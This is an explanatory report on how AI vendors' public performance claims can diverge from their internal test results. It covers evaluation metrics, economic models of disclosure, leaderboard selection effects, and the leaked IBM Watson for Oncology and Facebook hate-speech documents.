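# Gaps between AI vendors' internal evaluation findings and their public performance claims

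## What counts as a gap, and what it takes to show one

What artificial intelligence (AI) companies say publicly about their systems does not always agree with their private test results. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Facebook product manager Kantor (2020) reported that, of the hate speech the company removed, it found about 95% before any user complained. The following year, CBS News' *Whistleblower* quoted an internal study in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of the hate on its platform. Both figures can be true. A company might remove 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, 38 of which its software found before anyone complained. Facebook (2021) denied misrepresenting its progress and asked the public to judge it on prevalence, the share of content views that contain hate speech.

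An internal finding is an unpublished result that the vendor, the company that makes the system, has about the system's performance or risk. A public claim is a statement about performance or safety that the vendor makes to buyers, users, investors, regulators or the general public, so a data sheet sent only to hospital customers counts. A gap is a difference between the two that would matter to someone relying on the claim.

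That last condition excludes trivial differences, such as when a vendor measures 91.2% and advertises 91%. The FTC (1983), the US agency that regulates misleading advertising, applies a similar threshold. It calls information material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it, and treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material.

### What a full case must show

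Anyone who accuses a vendor of hiding a bad result has to show what the vendor measured, what it claimed publicly, and that it knew the result when it made the claim. Most evidence covers only one or two of these.

A leaked study shows what the vendor measured, and the public statement is usually easy to find, but the study alone rarely shows who read it or when. An independent re-test shows that outsiders got a different number from the one the vendor published, but not what the vendor's own tests found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a system's properties, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. A re-test is an evaluation. Verifying a claim about a vendor's own tests requires the vendor's records, which outsiders mostly get through a court, a regulator or the company's invitation.

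Dates matter too. CBS News quoted a study from 2021, but Kantor's post is from November 2020. The study alone cannot show what Facebook knew when it published the 95% figure, though older documents might.

Knowledge is usually the hardest part to prove. A research team can hold a result that the people writing the brochure have never seen, and a bad number in a slide deck may not have reached anyone with the authority to correct the website. Regulators do not always need to prove knowledge, however. Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about a material point, regardless of what the seller believed. A ruling of deception under this test is therefore not proof that anyone lied or concealed a result.

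### The measures

Many disputes about gaps depend on a few measures that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a system screens 1,000 hospital patients for an infection that 40 of them have.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| System stays silent | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all patients who have the infection, is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Recall, the share of true cases that the system catches, is 30 of 40, or 75%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 30 of 150, or 20%. A salesperson could accurately say that the system catches three in four infections, even though four in five of the alerts a nurse sees are false.

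Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 87% here (870 of 1,000), but a system that never raised an alert would score 96%. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* (Isaksen, Nørregaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a "Blind Cardiologist" who cannot see the heart tracings. Knowing that about 2% of people have a certain rhythm disorder, this doctor diagnoses 2% of patients at random and is accurate 96.1% of the time.

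Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same system is used on a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 have the infection. If it still catches 75% of them and raises false alarms on one in eight of the rest, it produces 150 correct alerts and 100 false ones. Its positive predictive value rises from 20% to 60% without any change to the software. A vendor that tests on a ward with a high infection rate and sells to one with a low rate can quote a true figure that is of little use to the buyer.

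AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a system ranks patients. Most such systems give each patient a risk score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen patient without the condition, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the system put 32,640 of them in the right order. Because every pair has one patient of each kind, AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the threshold either. It is therefore useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital will get.

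In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital encounters. Its AUC was 0.89, but at a threshold that caught 82.4% of cases, only 11.4% of its alerts were correct.

A model's measured performance can depend heavily on the unit of counting. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a model that rescores each patient every 15 minutes. When they used only the highest score from each hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they judged the model hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to about 4%. The per-stay method is the usual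 one in the clinical literature, so a vendor could adopt it in good faith. Tuttle and colleagues argue that it still overstates the model's performance, partly because it discards false alarms that sound long before a patient falls ill.

### Five forms of gap

The clearest kind of gap is a direct contradiction. For example, a vendor might find in its own trial that its fall detector catches 60% of falls, but promise 90% in its brochure. Someone who has both documents still has to check that they cover the same version of the product and the same kind of user, because if they don't, the two figures may not conflict.

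A vendor can create a gap by leaving out results, even if every figure it publishes is accurate. Suppose a company tests its skin-cancer classifier in three hospitals and publishes only the two good results. According to the FTC, an omission is misleading when the missing information is needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from being misleading, but "not all omissions are deceptive", even if consumers would have benefited from knowing. An unpublished bad result therefore has to be judged against what the vendor said publicly. If the company had said nothing about accuracy and given buyers no reason to assume a particular level, it might not have had to disclose the third result, but advertising the other two creates a gap.

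In metric substitution, a vendor answers a question about one quantity with a true but more flattering figure for another. Suppose a bank asks a software firm what share of fraud its product catches, and the firm replies that 97% of the accounts it froze were fraudulent. The bank asked for recall, and the firm gave it positive predictive value. Metric substitution is hard to prove because each statement is true, and the charge depends on what was asked. Kantor openly defined Facebook's 95% as a share of what the company removed. Someone who read that definition has little reason to complain, but someone who asked how much hate speech Facebook removes and was told 95% has much more.

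A vendor can also define the outcome differently from the people who rely on the claim. For example, a chatbot maker might claim that its product "resolves" 80% of complaints, but count a complaint as resolved when the customer stops typing. Real cases are seldom so clear-cut, and specialists often disagree about the right definition. Isaksen and colleagues describe a dangerous heart rhythm that requires six consecutive abnormal beats under one American definition and three under a European one, so a model trained on the first will miss many cases under the second. Dutta and colleagues scored a single model on the same patients under three established definitions of sepsis, and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. A spread that large can make an ordinary product look impressive. A lower figure from an outside test can also result from a different definition. Karandeep Singh's team measured an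 AUC of 0.63 for a sepsis prediction tool where its maker, Epic Systems, had reported 0.76–0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

The last form is a claim that the vendor never tested. For example, a firm advertises that its hiring tool works equally well in forty languages but has tried it only in English. This is a gap even though the firm is not hiding a bad result, because the claim implies a finding that the firm does not have. The FTC (1984) takes this view in its policy on advertising evidence, which says that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. The advertiser must have that basis before the advertisement runs, and must have the tests if it uses a phrase such as "tests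 prove". Later evidence does not cure the violation, even if the claim proves true, though the agency may then decide not to sue. The vendor's knowledge is easier to show here, since a company can ordinarily find out whether it ran a test.

### Puffery and honest failure

Some exaggerated marketing makes no testable claim. "The world's friendliest assistant" is puffery, a boast that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not pursue it. But context can change whether a phrase counts as puffery. When a seller of television antennas called its product an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery, the FTC rejected that defense because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

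The more important exception is honest failure in a new setting, because it can look just like concealment from outside. External validation tests a system on data that were not used to develop it, such as the records of patients at another hospital. Either the developer or outsiders may run the test, and systems often do worse on it than on the original data.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, found lower performance in external tests than in internal ones in every study. In one of them, the model still caught about 85% of cases when tested on older people with injuries, but it cleared only 70% of healthy patients, down from 94%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* covers ten studies with comparable internal and external figures, and performance fell in eight and rose in two. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*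 calls this kind of deterioration "an expected consequence of dataset shift", meaning that patients, scanners and record-keeping differ from place to place.

A disappointing result at a customer's site is weak evidence that the vendor hid anything. The evidence is stronger if other customers had already reported the same problem to the vendor and it kept quoting the old figure. A vendor that tested in only one place but promised the figure would hold everywhere has made an untested claim.

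### How vendors test, and who sees the results

The developer of a predictive model normally divides its data into three parts: one to train the model, one to adjust it, and one for a single final test. Isaksen and colleagues warn that results from the adjusting stage are too optimistic, because the developer has fitted the model to those same patients' data. So a vendor can have two performance figures for one model before any customer has used it, and perhaps only the lower one should be published.

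Makers of general-purpose systems rely more on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with agreed scoring) and red teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures). Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) point out in *The Law of Evaluation* that makers usually run both before release, and that neither can show whether using the system causes better outcomes.

The developer's staff see these results first, and everyone else sees only a selection. Hospitals may receive performance documents that they cannot share. Fierce Healthcare quoted the Michigan researchers on an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly lost the right to check an AI product for itself, because the licence prohibited any "test or review" of it until last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

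Outsiders do some of the testing at frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these outsiders have mostly queried models through an external interface, without seeing the company's internal systems and records. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and that readers can rarely tell from public material whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on the safety rules they publish for themselves. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, with commitments to share summaries with the public, its staff and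 others. None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This does not show that any company has suppressed a report, but it means outsiders have no such commitment to hold a company to.

Vendors can have good reasons for showing different things to different people. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that laboratories give regulators and trusted evaluators more detail than they publish. This can protect sensitive information, but it also makes it harder for the public to work out who knew what. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, would have developers disclose whether they ran evaluations that they did not report, and give a timeline of when each audience received the results. An accuser could use that timeline to show when a vendor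 knew about a result, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit.

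## Why vendors withhold bad results: theory and laboratory experiments

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used slightly different models to argue that a vendor should gain no advantage by withholding a bad test result. Even if no law requires publication, they reasoned, buyers will notice the silence and assume the worst. Much of the later work tries to explain why real sellers still withhold information.

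### The unravelling argument

Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. The seller cannot lie, but can leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, such as "at least three apples".

A seller with a full box of 100 apples will label it, because an unlabelled box fetches a lower price. Buyers therefore infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99. The seller with 99 apples then gains by labelling too, since buyers would otherwise think the box might hold fewer. The same applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it. Economists call this unravelling. Vague labels don't help sellers either, because buyers read "at least six apples" as exactly six, knowing that a seller with seven would have said seven.

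In Grossman's model, a single seller will never deal with the same buyers again. Such a seller should gain the most from hiding information, but he still discloses everything. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. He also reveals everything that matters to the buyer.

If AI markets worked like this, buyers would assume that a company that published no error rate had the worst possible one, and almost every company would publish. But the argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that disclosure has no downside for the seller. A software firm may have to pay to have its results validated, and publishing them may tell its rivals something useful. The second is that buyers can check the claim afterwards, as they can by counting apples. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify,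 with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. Much AI marketing is closer to the doctor's claim.

The argument also assumes that buyers are sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news, and that they know the seller has a result to hide. Milgrom acknowledged that this last assumption is demanding. In his model, the buyer can verify both each fact about the product and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know".

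### When buyers cannot tell whether a test was run

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* summarises the answer that Dye and others developed. Some sellers have no information about their product and cannot prove it. Buyers therefore can't assume that every silent seller has bad results, so sellers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with none.

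A small example shows how much vendors can hide. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each vendor has a test result with probability p, and the result shows the product's true quality. Vendors publish a result if it is above some threshold x and otherwise stay silent.

Buyers then face two kinds of silent vendor. The untested ones make up a share 1 − p of all vendors and have an average quality of 1/2. Those hiding a result make up a share p·x and have an average quality of x/2. The buyers' best estimate of a silent vendor's quality is the weighted average of the two:

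[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A vendor whose result is exactly x must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Rearranging gives

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

If half of vendors have a result, x is about 0.41, so vendors hide the worst 41% of results. If nine in ten have one, x falls to about 0.24.

| Vendors with a result | Threshold for publishing | Silent vendors per 100 | Vendors hiding a result per 100 |
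|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71 | 21 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32 | 22 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 9 |

Buyers in this example value silent vendors correctly on average but misjudge nearly every individual vendor. With p at 0.5, the vendors that hide results have an average quality of 0.21 and sell at 0.41. Vendors that have never tested their product average 0.5 but also sell at 0.41, because the others' concealment lowers their price. More testing does not quickly solve the problem. As the share of vendors with a result rises from 50% to 90%, the threshold falls, but the number hiding a result barely changes because more vendors have a result they could hide.

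If buyers can see that a vendor ran a test, even if they can't see the score, they can infer that a silent vendor has a bad result, and unravelling starts again. Proof that a test took place can therefore be as valuable as publication of the score, which is one reason for registering clinical trials before they begin. It also helps if buyers only sometimes find out that a test took place. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who sometimes learn whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the information must be before the firm withholds it.

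*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. Even if buyers know that the seller ran the test, a seller with a bad result can stay silent and let them think the test was inconclusive. A useful record of testing would therefore have to show whether each test was conclusive.

Forcing vendors to publish every score could also discourage testing. In the example with p at 0.5, a vendor that tests receives an average price of about 0.59, because it publishes a good result and hides a bad one. An untested vendor receives 0.41. If tested vendors had to publish everything, both would average 0.5, and a vendor that cared only about price would have no reason to pay for a test. A disclosure rule might therefore need to be combined with a requirement to test.

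### Whether real buyers are sceptical enough

The buyers in these models draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do the same in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed. Since the senders had the information, unravelling theory predicts that they would reveal nearly all of it.

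In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. This failure differs from the one Dye described because senders can profit from silence even when everyone knows they have a result.

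Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when people did not get repeated feedback, so people may do better if they keep learning what silent senders were hiding. Buyers of AI systems have little chance to learn this way. A hospital might choose a new diagnostic tool once every several years and never discover what the vendor's unpublished tests showed.

An experiment with simulated AI products suggests that using a product is a poor substitute for having information about its quality. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants complete three kinds of task over ten rounds, one of which was spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When they had no information about the systems, they used AI too little if few systems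 were poor and too much if many were. They learned only slightly from experience.

Other participants saw each system's accuracy but not its data quality, a score representing how well it would generalise. Even this partial disclosure helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor ones. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. Under full disclosure, participants avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating everything.

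The experimenters, not the sellers, decided what participants in this study could see, so the results are evidence about how buyers use information. A vendor who could choose which score to show might leave buyers worse off than the study's partial disclosure did.

### Selection without lying

A vendor can also publish an inflated score without hiding any result its staff would consider bad. Suppose a laboratory trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each once, and releases the one with the highest score. Each score combines the variant's true ability with some luck. The highest score probably belongs to a lucky variant, so it overstates how good the model is.

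If the luck follows a normal distribution and is independent for each variant, the best of two scores is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the true level. The best of ten is about 1.5 above it, and the best of 27 about 2.0. On a test of 500 questions, the score of a model that gets 70% right in the long run has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The laboratory would therefore expect to publish about 73% with ten variants and 74% with 27. An outsider who re-tested the released model on fresh questions would expect to get about 70%. This gap arises even though the laboratory reported its result truthfully and has no record of the released model scoring 70%.

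Vendors can withhold bad results on public rankings, some of which have let companies test several model variants privately before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice on the ranking site Chatbot Arena and found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

Real variants are rarely independent, however. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so trying more of them raises the best score by chance less than the simple calculation implies. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated that 27 related variants call for the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, which is hard to estimate. In one family of small models, the correlation was 0.46 when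 the researchers treated individual questions as the source of chance variation, but 0.92 when they treated whole subjects that way in one of the two benchmarks. The best of 27 scores would still be about 1.5 standard deviations too high with a correlation of 0.46, and about 0.6 too high with 0.92.

A buyer who knew how many variants a vendor had tried could allow for selective reporting. Milgrom modelled a case in which a salesman has many pieces of data but the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who knows how many there are in total, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Milgrom suggested, but did not develop, an extension to buyers who cannot verify how many results the salesman has, as is usually true of people reading an AI leaderboard.

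Because the number of hidden variants is unknown, Yang and Chen ask how many a vendor could have tried before a published lead stops being statistically convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that three or more variants would be enough to undermine one third-place model's lead, while another model's lead remained convincing under every correction they applied. But of 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking, 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden variants, so for most of those claims ordinary noise is a bigger problem than selection.

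Companies can benefit from luck even when they test nothing privately. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied rankings based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Such contests are close, and on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in 20th place. The researchers proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a company improves its chance of coming first by submitting copies of the same model, because each copy collects its own votes and gives the company another chance at a lucky result.

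Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models concerned receive the lowest of their scores. A company that submits two copies of a model has to name one as the better, and a lucky high score for the other does not count. Companies may still gain a little from submitting copies, but the possible gain shrinks as the number of votes grows.

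### When a warning helps a rival

Researchers have only begun to model how AI companies disclose their own test results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI providers, benchmarks and regulators. It lists transparency mandates and audits as topics the simulation could address, but doesn't analyze them.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, examines a case in which disclosure can hurt a laboratory because competitors also learn from it. A frontier laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI system has a dangerous capability. A public warning would let defenders protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced systems, so a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, and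 in Ding's model they withhold such findings more often.

In Ding's numerical example, among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises the two shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Keeping the original reward and adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. About 31% of advanced laboratories and 33% of the others then report their findings, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings.

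Ding chose these numbers to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from real laboratories. The model also has no customers who might think less of a laboratory for staying silent, and this pressure drives unravelling. There is also little evidence yet that rivals respond in this way. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

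Published warnings are a poor guide to what laboratories are withholding, possibly because, in the model, a larger reward can leave the mix of advanced and less advanced laboratories issuing warnings unchanged even as rivals react more often. To measure the withholding directly, Ding proposes that laboratories be required to keep confidential logs of their evaluations with an oversight body or outside evaluator, who could compare the logs with the public warnings.

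## Evidence from leaked internal documents

No laboratory has to keep the kind of log Ding proposes, so outsiders often learn what a company's tests found only when an insider leaks the documents. Leaks from IBM in 2018 and Facebook in 2021 exposed internal findings about AI products the companies were publicly praising.

### IBM Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was IBM software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer center in New York, agreed in 2012 to help train it, and IBM began selling it in Asia a few years later. By 2018, IBM said 230 hospitals used it. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reported that the software had helped care for more than 84,000 patients.

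*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) draws on parts of two slide decks from June and July 2017. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented them. According to the slides, IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought the product "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

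In his slides, Norden largely blamed the software's training. One or two doctors for each type of cancer had made up hypothetical patients and told the software how they would treat them, though a hospital might have assumed that software trained with MSK had learned from the records of thousands of patients. IBM had chosen the number of cases "without statistical input", and it ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Hypothetical patients have no outcomes, so the software could not learn from them which treatments worked. It learned a few doctors' preferences, which sometimes departed from national guidelines.

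IBM described the software differently to customers. A product page dated February 2017 described software that "analyzes patient data against thousands of historical cases". Around May 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president whose division included Watson, said at an IBM event that the software "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

MSK told STAT that IBM had used real patients' records at first, in 2014, but then decided that hypothetical cases were better because standards of care were changing too quickly for old records to reflect them. That is a plausible engineering reason, but only a limited defense of IBM. A hospital that read the 2017 page would have thought the advice was still based on real cases. Kelly made his remark about ten months after the second presentation, and by then the slides had circulated widely among Watson Health's managers,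 though STAT did not report that Kelly had seen them.

In the most alarming example in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal hemorrhage. MSK said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. If so, the example is still evidence of what the software could recommend while IBM was selling it, though not of harm to patients.

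Later summaries of the leak were more favorable to IBM than STAT's original report. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* turned this into a claim that no patients had died as a result of hospitals using the product, which two slide decks could not establish. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* applied MSK's explanation to the unsafe recommendations in general, although it concerned only the bleeding patient.

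IBM had favorable studies that measured concordance, or how often Watson recommended the same treatment as oncologists. According to Cancer Health, results presented at a major oncology conference in 2017 astounded researchers. Norden's slides described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Even in an unbiased study, concordance would not measure whether patients did better. A Dutch company helping to introduce Watson told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the software would challenge doctors' thinking.

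Norden also advised against running a rigorous study at that point. He warned that it would be "very high-risk" and might have "serious adverse business consequences", because IBM was already selling the product around the world. His warning is a rare written example, from a senior employee, of the incentive described in the disclosure models, in which a vendor that cannot hide a bad result may prefer not to run the test.

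IBM replied that it had improved the software in response to customers' feedback and new evidence. It had issued 11 releases in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines for cancers from colon to liver. The product that hospitals were using in 2018 may therefore have been much better than the one Norden described, but the reply does not address what IBM had told hospitals in 2017.

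### Facebook's hate-speech figures

Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. Her lawyers used them to file at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One complaint accused Facebook of misleading investors about how much hate speech it removed.

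In February 2021, Facebook's chief technology officer reported in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* that, of the hate speech the company took down, automated systems had spotted 97% before any user flagged it (Schroepfer, 2021). This figure, which Facebook called its proactive rate, was up from Kantor's 95%. It had been 24% in late 2017 and 80.5% in late 2019, and Schroepfer presented the rise as evidence that AI was improving.

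If Facebook removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts and its software found 39 of those before users reported them, the proactive rate is 97.5%, while recall is 4%. The proactive rate does not count the 960 posts that stay up.

The proactive rate can rise when a company removes less. In the table, the software performs the same in both periods, but the company acts on fewer complaints in the second.

| | First period | Second period |
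|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed, found first by software | 39 | 39 |
| Removed after a user's complaint | 10 | 1 |
| Proactive rate | 79.6% | 97.5% |
| Recall | 4.9% | 4.0% |

*Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a Fox Business article that carried the opening of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reported that in 2019 Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful than it was. The extracts do not show how much of the rise to 97% came from these changes and how much from better software.

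The internal estimates also need careful reading, because accounts of the leak differ on what Facebook's staff counted. The *Journal* reported that a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the *views* of hate speech, and that another team put the figure at 3–5% in March 2021. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes the second team as saying Facebook was deleting "less than 5% of all of the hate speech posted", which is a share of *posts*. The two shares can differ widely. If software deletes most hateful posts within minutes, the deleted posts will account for a large share of hateful posts but a small share of the views of hate speech.

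Still, the estimates are all low. The second team called its figure optimistic and noted that more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%. A third document quoted by Kissane also put the effect at about 3% in many combinations of country and language, and a study of Afghanistan found that Facebook acted on only 0.23% of hate speech there. A reasonable reading is therefore that recall was in the low single digits, though the exact figure is uncertain.

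The 2019 note is more than a year older than Kantor's post, so at least one senior engineer had estimated a very low figure before Facebook published the 95%. The extracts do not show whether Kantor or Schroepfer knew of the note.

#### Whether the public figure misled anyone

Facebook usually defined its figure correctly, but many people misread it. Kahn (2020) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Facebook’s A.I. is getting better at finding malicious content* that the company's AI could flag "more than 94% of hate speech on its social media sites". Kissane found similar mistakes in *Fast Company*, *Ars Technica* and Bloomberg.

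Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made the same mistake about terrorist propaganda. On April 10, 2018, he told the Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content "that we take down". The next day, he told a House committee that the systems could identify and take down 99% of such content "in our system", a claim about recall. This may have been a slip, since he limited the figure of about 94% for hate speech that he gave the Senate in October 2020 to posts that the company ended up removing.

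A dispute with shareholders is better evidence of metric substitution. Before Facebook's 2021 annual meeting, some shareholders proposed that the company evaluate its response to false and divisive information. Just Security's *SEC Complaints* recounts that Facebook rejected the proposal as "unnecessary", partly because of its proactive rate for hate speech. The shareholders wanted to know how well the company was dealing with harmful content, but the proactive rate doesn't measure that because it leaves out everything the company missed.

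Rochefort and Rogoff (2021) concluded in *Cross-checking Facebook* that the public and internal figures were "not technically contradictory" but typified a long-standing strategy of obscuring information. The figures plainly don't contradict each other, but such a strategy is harder to establish from these two figures, since Facebook also published other measures.

#### What Facebook's reply answers

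In its October 2021 reply, Facebook asked to be judged on the prevalence of hate speech, which it said had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters, to about 0.05% of content views. It also objected that the leaked estimates left out demotion, in which Facebook may show a post to fewer people if its software can't classify the post with enough certainty to delete it. Facebook said that deleting more aggressively would remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech.

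Eight months before the leak, Facebook had already called prevalence its main metric because it captures "not what we took down but what we missed", according to the press call transcript for its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021). This weakens the charge that Facebook hid behind the proactive rate. In its reply, Facebook also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

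Facebook could also have been reducing people's exposure to hate speech by demoting it, while deleting very little of it. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (Rosen, 2021) reported that the prevalence of hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in a single quarter. Facebook attributed its improvements in prevalence that quarter mainly to changes in News Feed, according to the text reprinted in Adgully's *Prevalence of hate speech, graphic content and bullying dropped in Q4 2020*. The title of the 2019 note, "Demoting on Integrity Signals is not enough", suggests that the engineer behind the 2% estimate knew about this approach but considered it inadequate.

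But prevalence does not measure recall. Two platforms that each record 500 views of hate speech in a million could both truthfully report a prevalence of 0.05%. On one, hate speech might be rare and the software might catch none of it. On the other, the software might have prevented 95% of what would have been 10,000 such views.

An average also doesn't show who sees the hate speech. In UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Haugen suggested that harmful content might be concentrated among about 5% of people. If those people saw all the hate speech and each viewed as much content as anyone else, one in every 100 posts they viewed would be hateful, 20 times the published average.

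Facebook therefore had a reasonable answer to the accusation that it had concealed its most important measure, but it did not say how much hate speech it caught. Its reply neither disputed the leaked estimates nor offered a better one. Facebook pointed to a planned audit by the accounting firm EY, which would check whether it measured and reported its metrics accurately, but an audit of published metrics would not produce a recall figure that the company had never published.

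### How far a leaked document can be trusted

A dated document with a named presenter is good evidence of what some people in a company believed at the time, but weaker evidence that they were right. Norden's slides and the Facebook notes were working documents, and the people who wrote them may have been arguing for more staff or a change of plan. Colleagues may have disagreed in messages that nobody leaked.

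Selection is a more general problem. Kissane points out that leaked documents necessarily conflict with the company's public statements, since there would otherwise be little reason to leak them. A leaker who chooses the worst of ten honest estimates exaggerates a problem, just as a laboratory exaggerates a model's ability by publishing the best of ten scores. Kissane therefore relied only on points that several documents supported, and the low estimates of Facebook's recall meet that standard. Facebook also held all the documents that Haugen did not take, and it would have had strong reason to publish a much higher estimate if its staff had produced one.

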